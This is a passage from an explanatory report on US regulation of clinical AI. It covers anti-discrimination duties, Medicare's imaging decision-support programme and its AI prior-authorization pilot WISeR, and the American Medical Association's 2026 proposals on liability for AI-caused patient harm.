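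Hospitals and device makers both support rules based on risk, but they disagree mainly about who should do the monitoring. Hospitals have the stronger argument that developers should look for flaws, because a developer can compare results from many hospitals, while each hospital sees only its own. But developers need the hospitals' data on what happened to patients, so neither can do the monitoring alone.

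Andrea Downing, who co-founded a patients' rights group, told the FDA that a faulty AI device can cause patients extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their treatment plan changed. Ordinary reports of injuries and malfunctions rarely include these burdens.

### A federal duty on those who use the tools

Device law mostly regulates the company that makes the software, but a federal anti-discrimination rule places duties on hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive money from the federal health department. Section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) covers tools that support clinical decisions, including tools that are not devices or not computerised. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas and calculators among the examples.

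The rule forbids these organisations to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such a tool. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The ban took effect on 5 July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025. The rule was still in force in mid-July 2026.

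For example, many laboratories once used a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same test results, which could delay their referral to a specialist. Because race is one of the formula's inputs, a hospital that still used it would have to identify it and make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination, perhaps by switching to a formula without race. The rule does not ban every use of these characteristics. Age, for instance, is often medically relevant.

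A hospital has no specific duty to look for problems in an AI model that never receives a patient's race but still performs worse for one group. The general ban could apply, but a doctor treating one patient at a time would probably not notice the problem. Even when race is an input, the hospital may need the developer to reveal this. DLA Piper (2024) explained that federal officials expected a separate disclosure rule for certified health software to help hospitals learn which tools used characteristics such as race. Hospitals still had to exercise due diligence when they bought and used the tools.

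An organisation that breaks the rule can lose federal funds, although officials must first seek voluntary compliance. The rule gives the government some power over how doctors use decision software, so it comes closer than device regulation to what the Stanford physicians feared. But that power is limited to preventing discrimination, and the government does not use it to decide which tests a doctor may order or what Medicare will pay for.

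## Two Medicare programmes that check doctors' orders with software

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has twice set up a programme that uses software to check what doctors order. Both come much closer than device law to the government control that the Stanford physicians expected. In 2014, Congress required doctors to consult a decision system before ordering an advanced scan, but CMS never enforced this and withdrew the rules at the start of 2024. The other programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies there use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments.

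### Consulting software before a scan

Section 218(b) of the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 covered CT, MRI, PET and nuclear medicine scans, mostly for outpatients. Its purpose was to make more of these scans meet "appropriate use criteria", which are rules about which scan, if any, suits a particular medical problem. The plan, as CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* describes it, had these steps:

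1. When ordering a scan, the doctor or a member of the doctor's staff consults an approved decision system.
2. The system reports whether the order meets the criteria, fails to meet them, or concerns a problem that they do not cover.
3. The doctor decides whether to go ahead.
4. The clinic or hospital that performs the scan records the consultation on its claim to Medicare.
5. Once penalties begin, Medicare can refuse to pay a claim that lacks this record.
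6. Doctors whose ordering is unusual enough to make them "outliers" need prior authorization for later scans.

The law required doctors to consult the software but not to follow its advice. If a doctor ordered an MRI scan for someone with a week of ordinary back pain, the software would probably advise against it. The doctor could order the scan anyway, and the claim would still meet the programme's requirement as long as it recorded the consultation.

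Doctors' organisations also wrote many of the criteria, much as local doctors had written the norms for the review organisations of 1972. The advice carried more force because doctors who ignored it too often could be required to seek prior authorization. However, CMS never published its method for identifying these outliers, so doctors could not know how often they could ignore the advice before facing that requirement.

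### Why the penalties never began

Doctors could take part voluntarily from July 2018. In January 2020, CMS began a test period in which Medicare still paid claims that lacked the record. It extended this period because of the pandemic, and later put off the penalties until January 2023 at the earliest. In 2022 it delayed them indefinitely, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS delays enforcement of Appropriate Use Criteria for advanced imaging*. In November 2023, it paused the programme for "reevaluation" and cancelled the regulations with effect from 1 January 2024, without setting a restart date.

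The main obstacle was billing. One doctor ordered the scan and consulted the software, but a different clinic often performed the scan and sent the claim. Reed Smith's *It has been a long road toward finding the right diagnostic scan* (2025) explains that the automatic checks on claims had blocked the programme, and that the penalties would have fallen mainly on imaging centres. A centre could have lost its payment because the ordering doctor forgot to consult the software.

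Doctors who ordered scans disliked the programme too. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* describes "administratively burdensome, costly, and duplicative hoops". This complaint is more about paperwork than lost independence, although the two are hard to separate when payment depends on the paperwork.

### Did the advice change what doctors ordered?

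The best evidence is a randomised trial at one medical centre, summarised in *Improved Appropriateness of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging After Implementation of Clinical Decision Support* (Chepelev, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The trial divided 3,524 doctors and other clinicians into two groups, and for 12 months only one group saw warnings about inappropriate orders. That group's orders rated doubtful or poor fell by 6 per cent. But the numbers of high-cost and low-cost scans did not change significantly, so the warnings may have improved the choice of scans, or merely the reasons doctors entered for them, without saving much money.

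Medicare had run its own demonstration from 2011 to 2013, covering 117,348 orders. Among the orders that the software could rate, appropriate ones rose by 7.3 per cent and inappropriate ones fell by 4.7 per cent, but up to two-thirds of all orders were ones it could not rate.

Chepelev and colleagues' own study was much larger. They used records from 288 American institutions between 2017 and 2019 to study 10,123 clinicians who had each ordered at least 200 scans through the same decision system. The system rated 54.5 per cent of clinicians' first ten orders "usually appropriate", compared with 57.5 per cent of the last ten of the 200. The share rated "usually not appropriate" fell from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent.

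The study had no records from before the hospitals installed the software and no comparison group, so other campaigns against unnecessary scans could explain the change. Some of its authors worked for the company that sold the system, but independent statisticians at Harvard analysed the data.

Doctors could also have learned to get better ratings without changing their decisions. For example, a doctor could describe every patient with abdominal pain as a suspected case of kidney stones, because the system rated CT scans for that favourably. If many doctors had done this, their orders would have been concentrated in a few favourable descriptions. In a smaller sample of CT orders, however, the number of different descriptions rose from 1,765 to 1,857. This is reassuring, but Chepelev and colleagues concede that gaming could still explain the whole improvement. Doctors would have had much more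 reason to game the system if Medicare had started punishing outliers.

Estimates of the savings also differ widely. AHRA's *CMS Proposal Rescinds Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) Regulations* reports that CMS expected the programme to save Medicare $700 million a year. According to Imaging Technology News (2026), supporters of a revised version now project savings of about $2 billion over ten years for Medicare (about $200 million a year), plus $1.5 billion for patients. The randomised trial found no significant fall in high-cost scans, so even the lower estimate may be optimistic.

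### The attempt to bring it back

The American College of Radiology (2024) told its members that CMS encouraged hospitals that already had the software to keep using it. In 2025, members of Congress proposed the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act to revive the programme. Under the bill, the ordering doctor would declare that the consultation had taken place, and the government would audit these declarations later instead of checking every claim before paying it.

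This would solve the billing problem, but it might give the government a clearer view of what doctors do. Under the U.S. Senate's *Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act*, the decision software itself would send information to the health secretary. Doctors worried about government control might prefer the old arrangement because it was too clumsy to enforce.

The American College of Radiology supports the ROOT Act. In May 2026, its chief executive urged a House subcommittee to advance the bill (American College of Radiology, 2026). The college has an interest in the bill because it publishes the largest set of approved criteria. In June, Baugh (2026) wrote in *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* that momentum for changes to doctors' pay had opened a possible route through Congress. On 14 July, three members of the House, all doctors, included the ROOT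 Act in a wider payment bill, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*.

Radiologists have long presented decision software as a better alternative to prior authorization. *Summary of the proceedings of the international forum 2016* reports that Bib Allen of the American College of Radiology argued that doctors disliked prior authorization because its criteria were hidden and they learned from it only how to game the system. He also complained that it delayed diagnosis. Medicare has nevertheless moved towards prior authorization since pausing the imaging programme.

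### How a request moves through WISeR

Traditional Medicare usually pays for a treatment after the patient has had it, and staff review less than 1 per cent of claims by hand. It already required prior authorization for a short list of services, such as some outpatient procedures and repeated ambulance trips. In July 2025, CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced a six-year trial adding to that list. The trial, called WISeR, covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS assigned one contractor to each of the six states.

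Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor can send a request and the patient's records either to the WISeR contractor or to the regional company that processes Medicare claims, which forwards them to the contractor. The contractor uses software and clinical staff to compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

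If the contractor approves the request, the approval lasts 120 days and Medicare will generally pay the claim. If the software suggests a refusal, a clinician has to review the request and confirm that it does not meet the criteria before the contractor can refuse it. The guide requires no such review before an approval, so software alone can approve a treatment.

After a refusal, the contractor has to send the doctor a detailed explanation. The doctor can add missing records and resubmit the request as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. But the doctor can use Medicare's formal appeals process only after giving the injection without approval, submitting a claim and having Medicare deny it. If the appeal fails, the clinic or the patient could have to pay.

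The doctor can also skip the request and give the injection straight away. The regional company then holds the claim while the WISeR contractor asks for the records, which the clinic has 45 days to supply. The contractor decides within three days of receiving them, and the clinic can appeal against a denial. The programme generally excludes emergency department care.

A doctor who makes at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90 per cent of them approved becomes exempt from these checks for a year or more. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. Exempt doctors must still supply records for up to ten claims a year, and can lose the exemption if too many of those claims fail.

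### How the contractors earn money

A contractor earns nothing for approving a request, but when it refuses one, it can receive a share of what Medicare would probably have paid. CMS starts with the average cost of the treatment in the area and subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare was already denying before WISeR. The contractor receives 25 per cent of the remainder, less any reduction for poor quality.

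Take a nerve stimulator that costs Medicare $20,000 on average, in a state where Medicare already denied 10 per cent of claims for it. These figures are invented, but the formula is CMS's:

- **Spending that counts as saved:** $20,000 × 0.90 = $18,000
- **Contractor's share:** $18,000 × 0.25 = $4,500
- **Share with the worst quality score:** $4,500 × 0.90 = $4,050

CMS does not pay the contractor if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and it takes the money back after a successful appeal. In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS argues that the contractor also has a reason to decide correctly the first time. The contractor receives only one payment per patient for a given treatment and has to cover the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions, and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the programme.

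These safeguards work best when doctors challenge refusals. If a contractor wrongly refused ten stimulators and doctors got eight of the refusals reversed, the contractor would still earn $9,000 from the other two, minus the cost of handling the resubmissions. It would have earned nothing by approving all ten. The quality score is a weak deterrent because it reduces payments by at most 10 per cent, so preventing wrongful refusals depends mainly on the threat of audits and removal.

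The formula also counts every lasting refusal as saving the average amount, without subtracting the cost of any treatment the patient has instead. A patient who is refused a stimulator may need other care that Medicare pays for, so the contractor's payment could exceed a quarter of the real saving.

### The government's case

The best argument for WISeR is that some of these treatments do not help patients and some claims are fraudulent. CMS (2025) argued that the problem harms patients' health as well as Medicare's finances. Checking before treatment can spare a patient an unnecessary operation, while checking afterwards can at most recover the money. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the agency cited an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending. That figure covers all health care, so it does not show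 how much of the spending on these 13 services is wasted.

CMS also stresses that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. The contractors must apply the existing national and local criteria, and doctors must supply the same records as before, but earlier. A doctor who follows the criteria should therefore lose only some time. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, already review requests in a similar way.

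This argument is reasonable if the contractors decide quickly and correctly. Several were slow in the first three months, and it is hard to tell how often their decisions were correct.

### The first months of WISeR

CMS itself sent letters of complaint to four of the six contractors between January and March 2026. The letters became public on 27 October because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had sued for records about the programme. Hanson describes the letters and the two replies that CMS released.

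| Contractor | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start; clinical review unaffected |
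| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None released |

These letters are good evidence of delays, since CMS had no reason to exaggerate the failings of its own programme. They also show that CMS was supervising the contractors, since it demanded a plan from Innovaccer to correct the problems and threatened to withhold payment. But as Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

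About 1,000 pages that EFF released earlier contain more figures. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes a request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of another 800 pages in October.

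The number of denials does not show how many were wrong. A programme aimed at overused treatments should deny some requests, and a contractor can also deny one because of a paperwork error. It would be more useful to know how many denials doctors later got reversed and how many an independent clinician would have approved. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS to publish more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

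In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. An Ohio doctor wrote on a feedback form that three patients had cried at the bedside while they waited for approval of a procedure to treat spinal fractures. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in such forms, so the forms cannot show how common these delays were.

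*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived to find that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours of driving.

Much of the trouble had little to do with AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to the Ohio portal. It also reports that some Arizona doctors got Zyter's approval and then had their claims denied because of a billing mismatch. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Yet Ohio doctors were still complaining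 in March of waiting weeks for answers. One had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number, which doctors need for billing.

### Who makes the decision?

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the health department's notice about WISeR was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the notice was only guidance, and that the programme was voluntary and changed no one's rights. GAO rejected these arguments in its legal decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

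GAO found that doctors' participation was largely involuntary. A doctor in the six states who provides one of these treatments must either ask for approval or face a review before payment. GAO also found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the WISeR contractors. The regional companies still formally approve or deny claims, but they have to follow the contractor's decision.

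This was a transfer between private companies, since the regional companies are private insurers working for Medicare. They already had the power to deny claims. The important differences are that they reviewed few claims before payment, and that CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, not for the spending they prevent. GAO thought these changes could affect which claims Medicare pays, but that the actual effect was still unclear. GAO's decision is therefore strong evidence of who has the power, but it doesn't show how well the contractors use it.

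The decision allowed opponents to seek a vote on repeal. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a repeal resolution. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR a month earlier, but that bill stalled. A temporary spending law kept the programme running until 11 December 2026, and Hanson suggests opponents could try to end it through the next spending bill.

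### Did the software add control?

In the imaging programme, the doctor saw the software's advice before deciding what to order. In WISeR, the contractor's staff see the software's result after the doctor has decided, and the doctor sees only the staff's letter.

| | Imaging programme | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the software | The doctor ordering the scan | A company reviewing the doctor's request |
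| If the software disagrees with the doctor | The doctor can order the scan anyway | A clinician reviews the request and may refuse it |
| What payment depends on | A record that the doctor consulted the software | The contractor's decision that the treatment meets Medicare's criteria |
| Who first loses money | Usually the clinic that performed the scan | The clinic that treats without approval, or its patient |
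| Further control | Prior authorization for outliers, never introduced | Exemption for doctors with high approval rates |

The control over doctors here comes mainly from the link to payment, rather than from the software. If WISeR's contractors employed only nurses and doctors, with no AI, a doctor would still have to send records, wait for an answer and risk a refusal. Doctors in Ohio had to wait for approval even though the contractor's software was unfinished. If Medicare gave doctors WISeR's AI and paid them regardless of its advice, they could ignore it.

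The imaging programme is also evidence that a good decision system does not give a government power over doctors unless those who ignore it face consequences. Its decision systems worked well enough for hospitals to process millions of orders, but CMS could not make the link to payment work, so the government gained little control over doctors.

WISeR does more than carry out old rules, though. Medicare's criteria for covering these treatments have not changed, but a rule affects doctors much more when staff apply it to every claim than when they apply it to very few. CMS also waived legal provisions that might have limited its use of prior authorization or its choice of who performs it. The government therefore gained control over medical practice through a policy decision rather than a new technology.

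AI may still make this control easier to expand, because checking thousands of requests becomes more practical if software can sort the routine ones cheaply. CMS chose the contractors partly for their experience with such tools. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances among possible additions. If CMS added MRI scans, doctors who had objected to consulting software before ordering one might have to ask a contractor for approval instead.

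The AI could also change individual decisions. The AMA warned CMS that outdated or biased training data could lead to wrongful denials. A clinician must review every denial, which helps, but a tired reviewer may accept the software's suggestion much as a busy doctor accepts a recommendation from a clinical decision system. EFF points out that the public knows little about the contractors' systems. An independent audit could test whether reviewers really check the software's suggestions by comparing the decisions they make with and without them.

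### Who answers for harm from a delay?

CMS's guide has deadlines for contractors but no rule on who compensates a patient harmed by a late decision. A slow contractor can lose part of its payment or its place in the programme, but none of that money goes to the patient. A successful appeal makes Medicare pay for the treatment but doesn't compensate the patient for months of pain or a condition that has worsened.

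The patient could try to sue the contractor, the doctor or both. A California appeal court considered a similar problem in *Wickline v. State* (1986). A doctor had asked the state's Medicaid programme to cover eight more days in hospital for a patient after an operation, and a reviewer allowed four. The patient went home, developed complications and lost a leg. The court did not hold the state liable, because her doctors had decided to discharge her and had not protested against the shorter stay. It added that a payer could be liable if a flaw in its cost controls caused harm. But a doctor who complied without protest could not avoid responsibility by blaming the payer.

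One state court's ruling about another programme does not settle the question for WISeR. A contractor might also argue that it shares some of the government's legal protection. But the case suggests that a doctor who thinks a delay is dangerous should request a faster review, challenge a refusal and keep a record of doing so.

A request for a patient in severe pain whose life is not in danger may not qualify for the two-day review. The doctor can treat the patient without approval, but the clinic then risks not being paid. If the doctor waits, the patient may blame the doctor for a delay that the contractor caused.

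## The American Medical Association's liability proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the AMA made two proposals about who should be held responsible when clinical AI harms a patient. On 29 October, it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations. Two weeks later, it called for laws to protect doctors from liability. The November policy goes much further than the October framework, and the two are not fully consistent.

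### The October framework

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the AMA's framework as a follow-up to its recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA gives vendors, health systems and physicians distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA objects to the expectation that doctors will answer for harm that AI causes to patients when they have so little control over how companies build the tools and hospitals install them.

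The principle behind the framework, as Tanner reports it, is that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. The AMA has held this view since at least 2019. The policy it adopted that year, which Nashville Medical News reproduces, named design, development, validation and implementation as the stages at which someone could avert harm. In a hospital, the principle would divide responsibility roughly as follows:

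- **The developer** knows what data the model learned from and how it performed in tests, so it would answer for a model that misreads scans from one group of patients.
- **The health care organisation** chooses the product, connects it to the records and decides how much time doctors have, so it would answer for using an adult dosing tool on a children's ward.
- **The doctor** knows the patient, and would answer for following advice that the patient's condition plainly ruled out.

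The principle is harder to apply when one party knows about a risk and another has to prevent it. A developer may know that its program works badly with images from portable X-ray machines, but only the hospital can stop using the program on those images. The developer is then responsible for warning the hospital, and the hospital for acting on the warning. If the developer gives no warning, the hospital cannot be expected to prevent the harm.

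Contracts can also shift a developer's liability back to the clinic. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets indemnity clauses, in which a customer promises to reimburse the vendor for damages and legal costs. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 70 per cent responsible and the clinic 30 per cent. If the clinic has signed a broad indemnity clause, it may have to pay the developer's $700,000 as well as its own $300,000. Malpractice insurance often excludes liability that the insured took on by contract, so a small practice could have to pay the $700,000 itself.

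The AMA's objection is sound, because a developer that can pass on the cost of its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. But a ban on indemnity clauses alone would not have changed the result in the Alabama heart-screening case, because the court relied on a different part of the licence.

### The November policy

In the second week of November, the AMA called for federal and state legislation. Bettelheim describes three main requests:

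1. **Protection for doctors:** a doctor who used an AI product as intended would not be liable if the product injured a patient.
2. **Duties for AI companies:** they would have to carry adequate liability insurance, and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
3. **Liability for those who require a tool:** hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible if the required use of a particular product led to a harmful error.

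In its 2026 policy, the AMA asked for statutes based on principles it had been developing for years. Its 2019 policy assigned "all applicable liability" to whoever mandated the use of AI, and held that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. In its 2023 principles, the AMA promised to keep pressing for limits on doctors' liability. Jesse Ehrenfeld, its president at the time, told TechNation that the party best able to reduce the risk was often the developer, vendor or buyer rather than the physician. When the White House was preparing its AI action plan, the AMA listed "appropriate apportionment of liability for AI errors" among the things needed to build trust.

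In October, the AMA said that doctors were among those who share responsibility. In November, it argued that patients should bring claims against manufacturers and vendors, and possibly against health systems that require a tool, instead of suing the doctor for malpractice. The two positions are consistent only if the protection does not cover the doctor's own responsibilities, which depends on what it means to use a tool "as intended".

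### What does "as intended" mean?

On a narrow reading, doctors use a tool as intended if they enter the right data for the right kind of patient and follow the instructions. This reading would protect a doctor who accepted an absurd dose without looking at it. That would go well beyond sharing responsibility, since the doctor would escape liability for skipping the one step that nobody else could do.

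On a broader reading, intended use includes checking the advice with ordinary professional care. The law would then add little, much like the protection Congress gave doctors who followed federal review norms in the 1970s. It might still save a careful doctor some time in court if it let a judge dismiss the claim early.

The broader reading seems hard to avoid for decision software that is exempt from device regulation. Such software is exempt partly because its developer does not intend doctors to rely on it primarily, so a doctor who accepts its advice without reading it is arguably not using it as intended. The AMA's protection would therefore be weakest for the software that the FDA has not reviewed.

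Developers could also abuse the phrase "intended use". A company might write in its manual that the program is intended only for patients with complete records, and only if a doctor independently verifies every recommendation. Few doctors on a busy ward would meet those terms, so the company could blame almost every injury on misuse. A legislature could prevent this by defining intended use according to how the company advertises the product and expects hospitals to use it, as well as what the manual says.

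### Three versions of one injury

Suppose again that a doctor follows a program's advice to give full-dose gentamicin to a patient with failing kidneys, who then loses his hearing. The table shows the likely results if legislatures adopted the AMA's proposals. In every version, the patient would also have to prove that the right dose would have saved his hearing.

| Situation | Who would probably pay | What else the patient would have to prove |
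|---|---|---|
| The doctor chose the program and could see the kidney test | The doctor, unless the law protects anyone who followed the instructions | A competent doctor would have noticed the test and lowered the dose |
| The hospital required doctors to use the program | The hospital, perhaps with the developer | The hospital required the program, and the program's error led to the dose |
| The program used an old kidney test, and the doctor could not see the new one | The developer or the hospital, depending on where the new test went missing | Which of them was at fault and, in a product claim, that the program was defective |

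If the doctor could see the test result, there is little reason to change the present law. The doctor did not need to understand the software to notice that the kidneys were failing, and under the October principle he would be the person best placed to prevent the harm. The developer might still be partly responsible for a program that ignored kidney function. Under the narrow reading of the November policy, however, the patient would lose his claim against the doctor and have to prove that the program was defective.

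If the hospital required the program, its liability should depend largely on what it required doctors to do. A doctor who must open the program can still reject the dose, just as doctors in Medicare's imaging programme could order a scan against the software's advice. A doctor who needs a manager's permission to depart from the advice, or whose bonus depends on accepting it, has much less choice. The hospital should pay in those cases because it has taken over part of the decision. It is less clear that the hospital should pay for all the harm if it only required doctors to look at the recommendation and a doctor overlooked a kidney test on the same screen.

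This may make little difference to the patient if the doctor is an employee, since employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence anyway. It matters more to the doctor, because a malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a federal database that hospitals check before they hire, while a payment made only for the hospital is not.

The version with the missing test resembles the AMA's own example of a program that works from incomplete records, and it is the most convincing case for protecting doctors. A full dose of gentamicin is plausible for someone with healthy kidneys. If the program showed only "kidney function normal", the developer could have prevented the mistake by displaying the test date. If the hospital's connection to its laboratory had failed, the hospital was better placed to notice. A doctor who saw a date from last month and ignored it would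 again be partly at fault.

The patient may find it very hard to find out which of these happened. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and co-author of a 2025 report on medical AI, told Medical Brief that patients could struggle to learn how a product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused a poor outcome. The parties might blame each other and might already have shifted liability by contract. Michelle Mello, another co-author, considered courts well equipped to resolve the legal issues, but a patient still has to get to court with enough evidence. In this example, a better design is easy to propose, but the patient would need the program's logs to show which test it had used.

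### The argument that doctors should stay answerable

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In its 2024 guidance, the federation holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI tool's advice, and expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected it. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that this diverged from the AMA's belief in "shared liability". Cohen was surprised by how heavily the guidance emphasised physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they bought or installed AI badly. He also pointed to developers, but admitted that there were obstacles to suing them.

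The boards' position is stronger than these criticisms make it sound. A patient does not choose the software and usually does not know it exists. The doctor is the only person involved who has examined the patient, could lose a licence and can still stop the treatment. If the doctor is not answerable, each of the others can point to a stage that someone else controlled, as happened with the unread ultrasound film in Alabama. Holding one doctor answerable also gives the patient somebody to question.

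The AMA's own statements support this argument. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in August 2026 that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society had just released a framework that listed clinical judgement and responsible stewardship of technology among the physician's enduring duties. In November, the AMA distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. It is odd to ask that doctors not be liable for failing to exercise their judgement if that judgement is what makes AI safe enough to use.

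The AMA can reply that a doctor in the loop does not control the whole process. A surgeon is in charge of an operation but is not normally liable for a hidden crack in a scalpel. This reply is good when the kidney test is missing but poor when the test is on the screen.

The boards and the AMA also conflict less than they seem to, because licensing, which the boards control, is separate from the courts' decisions about who pays damages. A legislature could protect a doctor from a lawsuit and still let the board discipline the same doctor for accepting a system's advice without thinking. That would keep some pressure on doctors to be careful, but disciplining the doctor would not compensate the patient.

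### Would patients lose compensation?

Suppose 100 injured patients could win malpractice claims against their doctors today, but only 60 of them could prove a claim against a developer or a hospital. If a new law simply removed the claim against the doctor, the other 40 would receive nothing. Compulsory insurance would help the 60, who might otherwise win against a start-up that couldn't pay them, but it would not help the 40, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable.

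The AMA's demand for disclosure could raise the number above 60. A patient who can read the developer's performance data is more likely to be able to show that the program was known to fail in similar cases. But published averages seldom explain an individual error. The European Union's new product liability rules go further by letting courts order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect. If an American law took away patients' claims against doctors, it would need similar provisions to leave patients no worse off.

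Congress has combined legal protection with compensation before. Since the late 1980s, people injured by routine childhood vaccines have had to apply to a federal fund before they can sue the manufacturer or the person who gave the injection. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and a small tax on each dose pays for the fund. Administrators of a similar fund for clinical AI would have to decide which injuries the AI had caused, which is much harder when the patient was already ill.

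A simpler solution would be to let the patient sue the doctor, as now, and give the doctor a clear right to recover the money from whoever caused the error. The patient would have to prove only what malpractice law already requires. The doctor or the doctor's insurer, who are better equipped than the patient to investigate the software, would have to find out what went wrong inside it. But the doctor would still have to go through a lawsuit, which is a large part of what doctors want to avoid.

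### Would doctors become less careful?

A doctor who cannot be sued for accepting a recommendation has one less reason to spend five minutes checking it, and checking is already the task a hurried doctor is most likely to skip. The effect might be small, because most doctors would still care about their patients and their licences. But slightly less careful checking across millions of recommendations could injure many people.

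The protection would also favor doctors who follow the AI's advice. It may apply when a doctor follows bad advice and the patient is harmed, because the AI product contributed to the injury, but when harm results from a doctor's own decision to reject good advice, there is no faulty product to blame. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that the public already judges doctors more harshly for overriding a computer that turns out to be right. The AMA's law would add a formal reason to do what the computer recommends.

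This would bring medicine closer to the arrangement that the Stanford physicians of 1980 disliked most, in which a program's advice becomes the standard of acceptable practice. That could happen without a law requiring doctors to obey the program, as long as following it was legally safe and departing from it was risky. A legislature could reduce the pressure to follow the program by protecting any doctor who considered its advice and recorded a reasonable decision, even if the decision differed from the advice.

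### What developers can and cannot control

Developers have a serious objection to paying for every injury. They do not see the patient, and they cannot make a hospital install an update, train its nurses or keep its records complete. They also cannot always stop a clinic from using a program on the wrong patients, as the Alabama clinic apparently did. If developers had to pay for such choices, they would have to charge all their customers more to cover injuries caused by the most careless ones.

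The AMA's policy partly meets this objection, since a doctor who used a tool outside its intended purpose would lose the protection. Developers also have more control than they sometimes suggest. A program that receives a patient's age can reject patients outside the age range it was tested on, and one that receives a dated kidney test can warn that the test is old. It is reasonable to make a developer pay if it left out such an easy safeguard to add, but not if a hospital switched the safeguard off.

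Compulsory insurance would give developers another reason to measure their programs' errors. Suppose a program handles 100,000 prescriptions a year and causes two serious injuries that cost $500,000 each. The insurer would have to charge at least $1 million, or $10 per prescription. A developer that could prove it had halved the injuries might pay about $5. But a new product has no record of injuries, so the first premiums would be largely guesswork.

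### Utah and Doctronic

Doctronic, the company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, already has malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that the state was also considering shared liability. He thought this might be a sign that more technology companies would accept a share of liability, particularly for semi-autonomous uses.

Prescription renewal is a good place to try this, because the less a doctor is involved in each renewal, the harder it is for a company to argue that a doctor's judgement stood between its program and the patient. Suppose a program renews a blood-pressure drug for a patient whose latest blood test shows dangerously high potassium. The patient could argue that any competent doctor or pharmacist would have checked the test, and ask a court to hold the company to the same standard. This would probably be easier than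 proving that the software was defective.

The insurance is only modest evidence of a wider change. A company can insure itself against a claim and still deny liability, and a policy's limits and exclusions restrict how much it helps patients. Anderson said hospitals also worried that an AI agent could act outside their protected systems and expose private records, a kind of harm that malpractice insurance may not cover.

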